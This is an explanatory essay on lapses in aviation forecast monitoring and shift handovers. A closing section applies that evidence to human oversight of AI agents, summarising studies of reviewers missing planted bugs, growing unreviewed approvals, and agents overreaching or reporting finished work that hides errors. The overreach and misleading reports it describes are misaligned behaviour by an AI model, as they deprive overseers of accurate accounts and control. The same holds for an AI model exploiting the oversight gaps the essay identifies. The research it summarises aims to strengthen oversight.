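A single forecast office sees too few tornadoes in a year to show whether short staffing affects its warnings. The United States has about 1,400 tornadoes a year and 122 forecast offices, an average of 11 or 12 per office. If an office's detection rate fell from 65% to 55%, it would miss about one more tornado a year, which could easily be chance. To have a four in five chance of detecting a drop that size, researchers would need roughly 370 tornadoes from short-staffed shifts and as many from fully staffed ones. They would have to combine data from many offices and compare similar storms.

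The same difficulty affects shift changes. There appear to be no published data on warnings or amendments by time since the last shift change. The tornado records give each event's time and place, so researchers could match them with old rosters, but few tornadoes will have struck within half an hour of a handover. Airport forecasts need amending much more often. To begin, researchers would only need to add the time the forecaster on duty took over to Canada's response-time data, which already identify the office.

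## Which measures reduce lapses?

Canada has timed its forecast amendments since 1998 (Ricketts, 2025, *The Evolution in Aviation Forecasting in Canada (1995-2012)*). Its forecasters later wrote two programs that address lapses directly. Roving TAF (2002) lets a supervisor move airports from a busy forecaster to one with time to spare. TAFWarn (2004) lists the forecasts that no longer match the weather, or soon won't. Canada therefore had amendment times from before and after each program was introduced, but the published descriptions of the programs don't compare them. A comparison would also be hard to interpret, because Canada moved its aviation forecasting from seven offices to two in 2003 and 2004.

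### Catching the change

By 2008 Canada's aviation forecasters had about 180 airport forecasts to monitor (De Groot and Honch 2008, *TAFWarn*). The TAFWarn program checks the latest observation from each airport against the part of the forecast that applies at that hour. A forecast can fail this check on wind, on weather such as rain or fog, or on category, which combines visibility with the height of the cloud ceiling (de Groot's poster, also called *TAFWarn*). The program shows the reason for each failure and whether the problem is new or was already there an hour ago. Pointing at an entry brings up the last two observations and the line of the forecast that is wrong.

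TAFWarn then looks ahead by persistence, which means assuming that the present weather will continue. Suppose fog covers an airport at noon and the forecast has it clearing at two. At noon, the program shows the forecaster that the forecast would be wrong from two o'clock if the fog stayed. She then has two hours to decide whether the fog is still likely to clear.

A version under development in 2008 also scored each forecast's "health" from 0 to 100. It rated wind, category and weather as percentages and multiplied the ratings. Three ratings of 80% give a score of 51, so a forecast that was slightly wrong on all three would stand out before any single error was large enough to require an amendment. Freezing rain and thunderstorms with hail counted for more than other weather.

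De Groot found persistence very good at catching predicted changes that might not happen, but less useful for changes that nobody had predicted. Nobody had predicted the fog at the invented river airport, and persistence would have extended the clear weather observed at 05:53 all day. The earliest TAFWarn could have alerted the forecaster was 06:12, when the extra observation came in.

On the morning of the Mildura landings, the Bureau of Meteorology expected the fog at Adelaide to clear by 09:00, but visibility was still 500 metres at 08:38. A persistence forecast, which assumes that current conditions will continue, would have been more accurate. A program like TAFWarn could have warned 22 minutes ahead that the Bureau's forecast would fail. But the forecaster already knew about the fog and expected it to clear, so the warning might have made no difference.

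The developers planned to add automated weather guidance, which could predict fog that the forecaster hadn't. Ricketts describes TAFWarn as comparing forecasts with such guidance hour by hour, so they may have added it. De Groot reports no test of whether forecasters amended sooner with the program than without it.

Software can also catch mistakes that forecasters make when they amend a forecast in a hurry. When bad weather arrives an hour early, a forecaster may amend the main forecast but forget to bring forward the temporary conditions that go with it. Ling's *TAF Quality Improvement (TQI) Efforts in Canada* describes a check, added in November 2001, that flags this before the amendment goes out. Ling reports that the check often saves the forecaster from having to amend again at once, but doesn't give a count.

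### False alerts and silent failures

Persistence produces false alerts by design, because it flags every predicted change until the change happens. If fog clears on time on eight mornings out of ten, eight of the ten warnings are false.

A program that simply compares observations with forecasts can also produce more false alerts than true ones, even if it is very accurate. Suppose 180 airports report hourly and one observation in 200 shows that a forecast needs amending. If the program catches 95% of those cases and wrongly flags 1% of the rest, it will produce about 43 false alerts and 21 true ones a day.

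| | Observations per day | Alerts per day |
|---|---|---|
| Amendment needed | 22 | 21 |
| No amendment needed | 4,298 | 43 |

Only about a third of the alerts would be real. If a forecaster needs 20 seconds to dismiss a false one, all 43 would take the country's forecasters only about 14 minutes a day in total. The false alerts could do more harm by changing forecasters' habits. Nurses in the Philadelphia hospital responded more slowly after more alarms that needed no action, and forecasters may do the same. An office could make the program less sensitive, but then it would miss more real changes. TAFWarn marks problems that were already there an hour ago, which is a better idea because the forecaster can skip what she has already judged without losing any new alert.

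A program that stops working is more dangerous than one that alerts too often. TAFWarn appeared on a web page served by a local computer. If that page stopped updating on a quiet night, it would look much like a working page with no alerts. When the alarms failed in the Ohio control room, the screens likewise looked as if there was nothing to report.

As one remedy, the program can send a signal every minute to a separate computer, which sounds a buzzer if three signals in a row don't arrive. The buzzer has to be at the forecaster's desk, because in Ohio only the computer staff knew servers had failed. A forecaster who knows her program is down can check ten airports in about three and a half minutes, at 20 seconds each.

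The signal wouldn't reveal that a running program had stopped receiving observations. To find that fault, the office would have to feed in an invented observation from time to time and check whether the right alert appears. The case for both precautions rests on the Ohio accident and on reasoning, not on a trial in a forecast office.

### Spreading the work at busy times

Canada's two aviation centres, in Edmonton and Montreal, generally had 11 forecast desks operating around the clock for more than 180 airports. Van Wilgenburg (2015), in *Workload Sharing, Semi-Automation and Roving TAF*, calls this a very high number of airports per forecaster by international standards. The arrangement works because Canada is so large that bad weather almost never reaches every airport at once. When one forecaster has a storm, a supervisor uses Roving TAF to move some of that forecaster's airports to a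 colleague whose own airports have clear skies.

Supervisors could also add or remove desks, or send work to the other centre. In 2020 a COVID outbreak closed the Montreal centre for 17 days, and Edmonton and a military centre took over its forecasts. This shows that centres can transfer work over a long distance at short notice, but it doesn't show whether staff monitored the forecasts as closely after the transfer.

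Moving an airport to another desk is a small handover, because the new forecaster takes over one he wasn't watching a minute earlier, along with any plan his colleague had for it. TAFWarn was built to work with Roving TAF, so alerts about an airport moved with it to the new desk. The alerts couldn't pass on the colleague's plans, such as checking the camera at six.

The quiet airports are therefore the safest to move to a colleague. The forecaster handling the storm keeps the airports where she has a plan, and her colleague takes those that need little explanation. If she moves five quiet airports and they discuss each for a minute, the move takes ten minutes of staff time, five for each forecaster. But an airport where fog is about to form also looks quiet, and the one-minute discussion may be the only chance to mention the fog.

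The two forecasters also have to agree on who is responsible for what. In a video from the National Weather Service's *Humans in the Warning Process*, forecasters who haven't clearly divided a storm area both issue a warning for the same storm. With airports, it would be worse if each forecaster assumed the other was watching.

An office can also reduce peak workload by staggering its forecasts. Until April 2000, Canada updated about 185 airport forecasts at the same time and its area forecasts an hour later. It then began issuing the 24-hour forecasts for international airports first and the others one or two hours later. The change required no extra staff or handovers. Some users got their forecasts later, but this is probably a small drawback.

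A third way to free time is to let software write the easy forecasts. Ling and Moreau (2016), in *Development of a Semi-automated TAF Production System at MSC*, planned automatic forecasts for places where they expected fair weather, so that forecasters could concentrate on the rest. But surprise fog happens where the forecast was for fair weather. Forecasters who no longer wrote the forecasts for these airports would have less reason to look at them, and the experiments on complacency suggest that busy people would look less. Ricketts, who retired in 2012, understands that only a few forecasters use the automatic drafts.

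Neither Ricketts nor Van Wilgenburg reports a measurement of how reassigning airports affected detection delay. The claim that it helps rests on the sensible argument that a forecaster with fewer airports has more time for each.

It is unclear whether the centres still use Roving TAF in 2026. Van Wilgenburg described it in the present tense in 2015, and Ricketts mentions a linked tool that was rebuilt in 2016. NAV CANADA's *Changes to MSC Products* (2021) announced new software for producing airport forecasts from 2 December 2021 and mentioned neither Roving TAF nor TAFWarn. The new software may have replaced them or may work alongside them.

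### A better handover

The best-known test of a handover routine took place in hospitals and used I-PASS, a format for the briefing that one doctor gives another. The letters stand for illness severity, patient summary, action list, situation awareness and contingency plans, and synthesis by the receiver, who repeats the main points back. In the invented office, the night forecaster would have written "check the camera every few minutes from six" in the action list.

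Starmer and colleagues (*Changes in medical errors after implementation of a handoff program*, 2014) introduced the I-PASS handoff programme among trainee doctors at nine hospitals. They counted errors in 10,740 admissions between January 2011 and May 2013, before and after the programme began.

| Per 100 admissions | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical errors | 24.5 | 18.8 | 23% fewer |
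| Preventable harm to patients | 4.7 | 3.3 | 30% fewer |

That is about one fewer error for every 18 admissions and one fewer case of preventable harm for every 71. Briefings took about two and a half minutes per patient both before and after.

This was a before-and-after comparison. As the software company Soon points out in *Does a Structured Handover Actually Reduce Errors?*, the study had no random assignment and no group of hospitals that carried on as usual over the same months. The hospitals could have improved for other reasons. However, harm that reviewers judged unpreventable hardly changed, which counts against a general improvement and would be expected if better handovers were responsible.

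Even if the programme did cause the drop, the format may not have been the reason. The hospitals also trained staff in communication, had senior doctors observe handovers, and ran a campaign to keep the routine going. An office that only pinned up a checklist would copy one part of a package that Starmer and colleagues tested as a whole.

Surgeons have shown that staff can stick to the I-PASS handover format. Stenquist, Yeung and colleagues (2022), in *Sustained Improvement in Quality of Patient Handoffs After Orthopaedic Surgery I-PASS Intervention*, examined 705 written handovers and found that eight of nine elements were still much better 18 months later. Readmissions and complications didn't change significantly, but this is only mild evidence against a benefit, because many things besides the handover affect whether a patient returns to hospital.

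A structured briefing may also be quicker. Che, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Effect of mind mapping combined with the SBAR shift turnover model*, compared seven Chinese nurses who used a diagram and a fixed order of topics with seven who used their ward's usual method. Handovers took 1.86 minutes on average with the diagram and 3.02 without. One of the seven nurses with the diagram had an incomplete handover or record, compared with five of the seven without it, but this difference could be due to chance (p = 0.103). Each nurse also had to prepare the diagram beforehand, and the handover times don't seem to include that work. Preparing beforehand could still be worthwhile in a forecast office, because a forecaster can draw up a list at a quiet moment, while the briefing distracts two people just as the shift changes.

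American air traffic controllers also do part of the handover before the briefing, when the incoming controller looks over the position. Under the FAA's rules, controllers write down each piece of new information when it arises, so that nobody has to remember it hours later. They note the time when responsibility passes. Before leaving, the outgoing controller tells the incoming one about any omissions and gets help if the incoming controller needs it.

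The FAA doesn't report a test of these rules. EUROCONTROL's *Handover/Takeover of Operational ATC Working Positions* (2011) favours checklists and equipment because nearly all handovers already go well, which it takes to mean that controllers are about as reliable as people get. But a low failure rate doesn't show whether people could do better with training, more time or handovers at a different hour. A checklist also can't make an incoming controller use what he has heard, and in American error records failure to do so was about as common as an incomplete briefing.

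There is a better reason to have the outgoing person stay than to lengthen the checklist, because she knows the plan and can see whether her replacement is following it. But staying also takes more staff time. A desk staffed around the clock needs 168 hours of work a week, and the Canadian centres employed six people per desk, or 28 desk hours per person. Ten extra minutes at each of three daily shift changes add up to three and a half hours a week, an eighth of one person's desk time.

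Offices could also change shifts at a calmer time. In the invented office, eight o'clock would be calmer than six, but the night forecaster would have to work through the fog and stay awake two hours longer. An office with two desks could stagger the changes, one at half past five and the other at half past six, so that someone who has settled in is always in the room. Staggering takes no extra staff time, and an office could try it for a season and compare its amendment delays.

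### Staying alert on a quiet night

The National Weather Service's trainers advise forecasters to get up about once an hour, look away from the screen for ten seconds every half-hour, and switch roles when the stress becomes too much. The advice is for severe weather, when forecasters have too much to do, and the trainers cite no test of whether forecasters who take breaks notice more. The support for breaks on quiet watches comes from laboratory experiments, including Mackworth's, in which even a telephone call restored much of the observers' lost performance.

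Regular breaks can shorten the average delay in noticing fog, even for a forecaster who is alone at night and worries about leaving the screens. Suppose she takes five minutes off every hour and fog is equally likely to arrive at any time. One arrival in twelve would come during a break and wait two and a half minutes on average for her return, which adds 12.5 seconds to the average delay over the whole night. If the breaks make her 14 seconds quicker to notice fog during the other 55 minutes, they more than make up for that. The breaks would add less delay if a colleague covered for her or she had an alarm she could hear from the kitchen.

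Two forecasters could also swap desks halfway through the night for a change of scene. But a swap requires a full handover of every airport, so it makes more sense at 2:00 a.m. than at 5:30 a.m.

Test signals are invented events that software inserts among real ones. Airport security uses them, adding pictures of weapons to X-ray images of passengers' bags. They could counter the drift in criterion on long watches by making signals seem more common. Take a forecaster with a d′ of 3 who tries to make as few mistakes as possible and considers a miss and a needless amendment equally bad. Her best strategy depends on how common the signals are:

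| Observations that appear to need an amendment | Share she catches | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 21% | 1 in 14,000 |
| 1 in 100 | 49% | 1 in 820 |

Real forecasters presumably consider a miss worse than a needless amendment, so they should catch more than this in both cases, but the table shows how much expectation can matter when events are rare. Changing that expectation would take few tests. A forecaster watching ten airports that report hourly gets 80 observations in an eight-hour shift, so raising the rate of events from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 would take about three tests every four shifts.

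The software would have to reveal each test as soon as the forecaster opened it, or she might send out an amendment for fog that doesn't exist. The test would then measure how long she took to notice it, excluding the time she needs to decide. Amendment records don't contain this figure. But she would be practising her response to flags, so she might get no better at spotting fog on a webcam when the software hasn't flagged it.

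Experimenters have also tested giving the work back to the person for a while. In 1996 Parasuraman and two colleagues did this with the flight simulator from the complacency experiments. Partway through, they switched off the gauge software for ten minutes, so participants had to find the faults themselves. After the software came back on, these participants caught more of its failures than people whose software had run throughout. Switching it off only for people who had been monitoring badly also worked.

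This is the strongest evidence here for any measure against complacency, because it comes from a controlled experiment that measured missed failures. But the failures in the simulator came every few minutes, so the experiment can't show how long the benefit would last on a night with none. In a forecast office, the forecaster could write one airport's forecast from scratch each shift, compare it with the automated draft, and issue whichever was better. Three in the morning would be a better time for this than six, when the extra work would compete with other tasks.

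### One dawn shift change

On the bad morning in the invented office, nobody saw the 06:12 flag until 06:21, and the amendment went out at 06:34. The table shows how the same morning might go with several measures in place, if the night forecaster normally leaves at 06:15. In the table, the forecaster still takes 13 minutes to investigate the flag and write the amendment.

| Local time | What happens | Measure | Extra staff time |
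|---|---|---|---|
| 05:45 | Night forecaster starts a written list of what she is watching for | Action list | 3 minutes |
| 05:50 | A colleague at the next desk takes four quiet airports | Workload sharing | 4 minutes (two people for two minutes) |
| 05:53 | Air is close to saturation. She adds a camera check every five minutes from six | Action list | None |
| 06:00 | Day forecaster arrives and reads the list while she keeps watch | Reading before talking | None |
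| 06:05 | She sees fog on the camera, and they postpone the briefing | Avoiding a busy moment | None |
| 06:12 | Software flags the extra observation, which confirms the fog | Alerting program | None |
| 06:18 | She sends the amendment and begins the briefing. He repeats the plan back | Structured briefing | None beyond her late departure |
| 06:24 | He takes over, and she stays to watch | Overlap | 19 minutes past her usual time |
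| 06:34 | She leaves, and the four airports come back | Workload sharing | 4 minutes |

The amendment goes out 16 minutes earlier. Seven of those minutes come from seeing the fog on the camera before the instruments reported it, and nine come from reading a flag that would otherwise have gone unread during a briefing. The measures take 30 minutes of staff time, not counting the attention the colleague gives to the four airports.

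On a clear morning, the briefing can start at 06:05 and the night forecaster can leave at 06:21, which reduces the extra staff time to 17 minutes. If the valley has fog on 30 mornings a year, the office spends about 110 hours a year on the routine. This reduces the time the forecast is wrong by eight hours a year, but only if every foggy morning would otherwise have gone as badly as this one. With fog on three mornings a year, the office would spend 104 hours on the routine to reduce that time by 48 minutes.

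The written list takes the least time, about 18 hours a year, and it led to the camera check. An office with little money could use the list every morning and use the longer overlap and the shared airports only on mornings when fog seems possible, but this would leave it with less protection on mornings when nobody expects fog.

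## Does this evidence apply to people who oversee AI systems?

A programmer asks an AI agent, software that works through a job in several steps without help, to add refunds to a billing program. A few minutes later the agent reports that it has finished and the tests pass, and she must decide whether to accept the code. Like a forecaster with an automated draft, she is responsible for work that is usually right, has other things to do, and can accept the work with almost no effort.

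*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that people who approve one request after another stop paying attention to what they approve, and slowly lose the skills they would need to step in. This position paper bases much of its case on research into older kinds of automation. A sceptic could reply that reading a program has little in common with watching a gauge, so we can't use the old results to predict how many mistakes an overseer of AI will miss.

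### How the tasks compare

| | Watching an airport forecast | Reviewing an AI agent's code |
|---|---|---|
| How often something is wrong | On most nights, never | Varies with the agent and the job |
| How a fault shows | An observation crosses a fixed limit | Often only if someone reads closely or runs the right test |
| How long a judgement takes | Seconds to see a mismatch, minutes to decide whether it will last | Usually minutes |
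| How much one person covers | About ten airports | One agent or many, each with a long record of steps |
| Whether the item waits | No | Yes, unless the agent is already acting |
| When the truth comes out | Within hours | Perhaps months later, or never |

Like the vigilance experiments, studies of AI oversight tend to make failures common. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), 7 of the 18 actions each participant dealt with were overreach, meaning the AI assistant went beyond what the job required. If faults are rarer at work, experiments like this may overstate how reliably overseers catch them there.

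Faults in AI output can also be invisible to someone who reads only that output, whereas at an airport the next observation would reveal fog even if the software had ignored it. Shin (2026), in *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models*, gave four language models 64 written radiology cases, each with a lung nodule and a separate life-threatening finding. When asked to work up the nodule in detail, the models mentioned the other finding in 8% to 53% of cases. When asked for all significant findings, they nearly always mentioned it. A doctor who read only the work-up would see a competent answer with nothing obviously missing. Shin tested models, not overseers, and other models may behave differently, but the result shows why reading an output carefully may not be enough to catch an omission.

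### Checking in the wrong place

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, planted mistakes in an agent's code to see whether people would find them. Their 36 participants knew at least basic Python, and each completed six short programming tasks. In two tasks the agent's code was correct, in two it had a mistake that made the supplied checks fail, and in the other two it had a mistake that the checks didn't catch. The researchers told participants that the checks covered only basic functions and that passing them didn't guarantee correct code.

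In one task, the agent wrote code to keep a running total of a member's charges, but the code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example might not reveal the error, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the total should be zero.

Participants fixed 28 (39%) of the 71 hidden mistakes with a usable result. Dissanayake and colleagues traced how far participants got in each attempt.

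| Where the attempt ended | Number |
|---|---|
| Relied on the supplied checks alone | 6 |
| Checked further, but only in a general way | 23 |
| Tested a particular risk, but not the one that mattered | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the mistake without recognising it | 5 |
| Recognised the mistake but didn't fix it | 4 |
| Fixed the mistake | 28 |

In 37 of the 43 failures, people had done some checking of their own. This differs from the complacency experiments, where someone who looked at the right gauge in time could usually see the fault. A forecaster who checks the runway camera twice as often will see fog sooner, but a programmer will learn nothing new by running the same uninformative test more often.

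Participants rated their confidence at four or five out of five in 34 of the 43 failures (79%). An organisation that asked overseers to escalate only the cases they felt unsure about would therefore miss most of these mistakes. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the mistake and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. But they presumably spent some of the extra time repairing the code, so the difference doesn't show that a minimum reviewing time would help.

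Detection improved from 28% in the first three tasks to 51% in the last three. In between, participants saw how well their first solutions had worked. They were no more likely to make extra checks afterwards, but they recognised the mistake in 54% of attempts, up from 31%. Feedback or practice may explain the improvement. Forecasters get such feedback whenever fog arrives, but a programmer may never learn that a refund went wrong.

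Participants' expectations may also change quickly. They fixed 12 of 24 hidden mistakes that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so it could easily be misleading.

The experiment provides little evidence about long, quiet watches, where mistakes are rare, because four of its six tasks contained a mistake. The 39% figure also can't show whether people had trouble telling faulty code from correct code (low sensitivity) or needed strong evidence before calling code faulty (a strict criterion). Separating the two requires a count of how often people "corrected" code that was already right.

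### More than people can read

The programmers in that experiment could take as long as they liked, but many overseers can't. Conklin, Gao and North (2026), in *Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability*, consider a sailor on a submarine who handles weapons and sonar data and would also watch a security display for nearly a thousand pieces of networked equipment. They propose software that estimates the sailor's workload from the submarine's own data. More than 15 tracked vessels or three manoeuvres in an hour, for instance, would count as a high load. When the load was high, the software would hold back minor alerts, but it would show more of them whenever the submarine was communicating with the outside, because an attack is more likely then.

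This is a design proposal with no participants. Conklin and colleagues call its central claim, that such data predict how well people review, a hypothesis. They acknowledge that hiding alerts could make the sailor complacent, so they would log every hidden alert and sometimes have the sailor review alerts the software could have handled. A weather office could estimate workload in a similar way, from the number of airports close to a threshold. At dawn, though, the important alerts arrive when the forecaster has the least time, so holding alerts back would be riskier than moving some airports to a colleague.

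Participants were also short of time in the workshops that Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) describe in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*. Four groups of three people had 20 minutes to oversee an AI system that had graded 82 student answers. They often tried to check every answer, which left less than 15 seconds for each, and they found this ineffective and frustrating. The workshops were meant to produce ideas for better screens, not to measure how many grading errors people caught.

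Checking is also extra work, even when the AI has made the rest of the job easier. In *Feeling Easier, Working Harder* (2026), AI help with reading code raised people's workload for both short and long code, apparently because they had to judge the AI's explanation as well as understand the code. A practitioner interviewed for *The Psychological Costs of Artificial Intelligence Adoption in Software Engineering* (2026) described going through results line by line because "I'm accountable for it". However, *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* (2026), which questioned developers twice, found a shift from creating code towards verifying it, but no increase in reviewing itself.

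Better AI doesn't necessarily need much less human review. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy without human help differed by only 0.3 points. To reach a 76% reliability target, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's. That is a difference of 96 reviews per 1,000 jobs, which a manager could not have predicted from accuracy alone.

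### What happened when a company doubled its output

The best workplace evidence on reviewing load comes from a software company whose technology chief set a goal of doubling each engineer's output with AI in June 2025. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed 196,212 code changes proposed by 802 of its developers between January 2024 and April 2026. A developer's colleagues normally review each change before it becomes part of the product.

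The number of changes grew 3.1-fold, while the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5-fold. The share of changes that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from 39% to 21%. The share that received automated review rose from about 19% to 84%.

Percentages alone make it look as though reviewers were doing less. Combining them with the growth in volume gives a different impression:

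| For every 100 changes at the start | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| A person reviewed and commented | 39 | 65 |
| A person approved without comment | 50 | 146 |
| No person reviewed | 11 | 99 |
| Total | 100 | 310 |

People commented on more changes, but there were also 50% more reviewers. The typical reviewer commented on about three changes a month throughout, while the number of changes each reviewer approved without comment roughly doubled. Each person seems to have had a fairly fixed capacity for detailed review, and to have approved the rest or left it to software.

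He and colleagues measured comments, approvals and waiting times, not attention. A reviewer may read a change carefully, find nothing wrong and approve it without comment. Nor were reviewers just approving AI work without scrutiny. Changes labelled as AI-written drew about 9% more human comments than the same author's other changes, after adjustment for size, and took about 20% longer to go from the first human review into the product.

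The share of changes that undid earlier ones stayed flat or fell slightly, which counts against a sudden collapse in quality. But programmers undo only the mistakes that somebody notices. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a theoretical model with no data, describes a related problem in reviewing. The number of errors that reviewers catch is the volume of work, times the share that is wrong, times the chance of detection. Suppose 2% of outputs are wrong, and the chance of detection halves when the volume doubles:

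| Outputs | Errors | Chance of detection | Caught | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 20 | 80% | 16 | 4 |
| 2,000 | 40 | 40% | 16 | 24 |

The organisation finds 16 errors both times, but the number it misses rises sixfold, from 4 to 24. A weather service would discover most of those 24 when the weather arrived.

### Approving more with experience

Reviewers may also let more through for reasons other than workload. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed AI agents' code in public software projects over seven months. Across 11,429 reviews, the approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the later half. Comments on particular lines of code fell from 1.01 per review in the first tenth of people's reviews to 0.79 in the last tenth.

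In the same projects, the approval rate for code written by people fell from 37.8% in January 2025 to 29.1% in June, so the reviewers weren't becoming more lenient in general. The rise in approvals of agents' code was also more closely related to each reviewer's experience than to the date. This is evidence against the simplest alternative explanation, that the agents were improving for everyone at once.

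Yu and colleagues think habit best explains the results, because people who had merely learned to trust good code would still inspect it just as closely. This argument is weaker than it seems, because better code gives a reviewer less to comment on, and experienced reviewers may also have learned which jobs to give an agent. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they did not directly measure the code's quality.

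Even justified trust in an AI system can lead a reviewer to need stronger evidence before she flags a fault, as a month of harmless mist can for a forecaster. She may then catch a smaller share of the faults that remain. Whether this is worse overall depends on how many faults are left and how much harm each one does.

### What carries over

The older research predicted the direction of these results fairly well. People accept more of an AI system's work when they are busy and when its earlier work has been good, and they can feel confident while missing a fault. Mitchell and colleagues have good evidence for their claim that putting a person in charge of approval doesn't ensure that anyone catches mistakes.

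These studies give less support to Mitchell and colleagues' claim that oversight itself wears down the overseer's skills, because none of them measured the same people's ability to find planted mistakes before and after months of using AI. Mitchell and colleagues also warn that when developers train AI on people's responses, careless approvals could teach it to repeat its mistakes. That is plausible, and it would make inattention more harmful than in a weather office, but they argue for this effect without measuring it.

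The sceptic is right about the numbers, since even a single experiment doesn't give one detection rate for people who oversee AI. In *Looks Fine to Me*, people fixed 8% of the hidden mistakes on one task and 75% on another. Knowledge also seems to matter more than it does with gauges. Beginners fixed 17% of the hidden mistakes and advanced programmers fixed 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. In the older research, complacency affected both experts and novices. Reviewing code depends largely on knowing what to test, whereas anyone can quickly learn what a faulty gauge looks like.

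Mackworth's half-hour decline is probably the least useful figure here, because a code reviewer sets her own pace and a proposed change can wait. The decline would matter more for someone who waits for an agent to do something dangerous, which is much closer to a forecaster's night shift. Agents may create more jobs of that kind as they work for longer without help, though in a survey cited in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, 68% of 86 deployed systems ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a conceptual framework, uses the term "oversight saturation" for what happens when one person has many fast-moving agents to follow, but gives no number of agents at which this begins.

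None of the studies described here followed one person handing oversight of an AI system to another. Gaube and colleagues use "handover" to mean a person taking over from the AI when it fails. What happens between two people can only be inferred from other work. The record of an agent's steps, like a controller's radar, may not show what the outgoing person planned to do, such as check a change to a customer database at five o'clock.

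Mitchell et al. and Yu et al. both suggest rotating overseers, which could bring in someone whose expectations haven't drifted. Rotation would cause little disruption when each review is a separate job, but when an agent is in the middle of a long job, each rotation would also be a handover.

### What European law asks of overseers

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, which include some used in medicine, education and justice. According to Mitchell and colleagues' summary, overseers must be able to watch for anomalies, interpret the system's output, disregard or override it, and intervene. They must also stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated suggestion even when it is wrong.

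The duty doesn't apply yet. Amendments that came into force in July 2026 postponed the rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

Awareness of automation bias is a modest requirement, and it may not achieve much. Dissanayake's participants knew that the checks were incomplete, and people in the 1993 flight simulator experiment knew that the software could miss faults, but both groups still missed many. Neither experiment compared people who had been warned with people who hadn't, so the warnings may have helped somewhat. But a provider that met the requirement with a training slide would have little reason to expect better detection.

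Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe, which is a much harder test to pass. Since many AI mistakes never come to light, a hospital or school would have to plant some and count how many its overseers found. Fifty planted mistakes would be too few to show whether a new screen or a lighter workload had helped, because overseers who really catch 40% would typically score anywhere between 26% and 54%.
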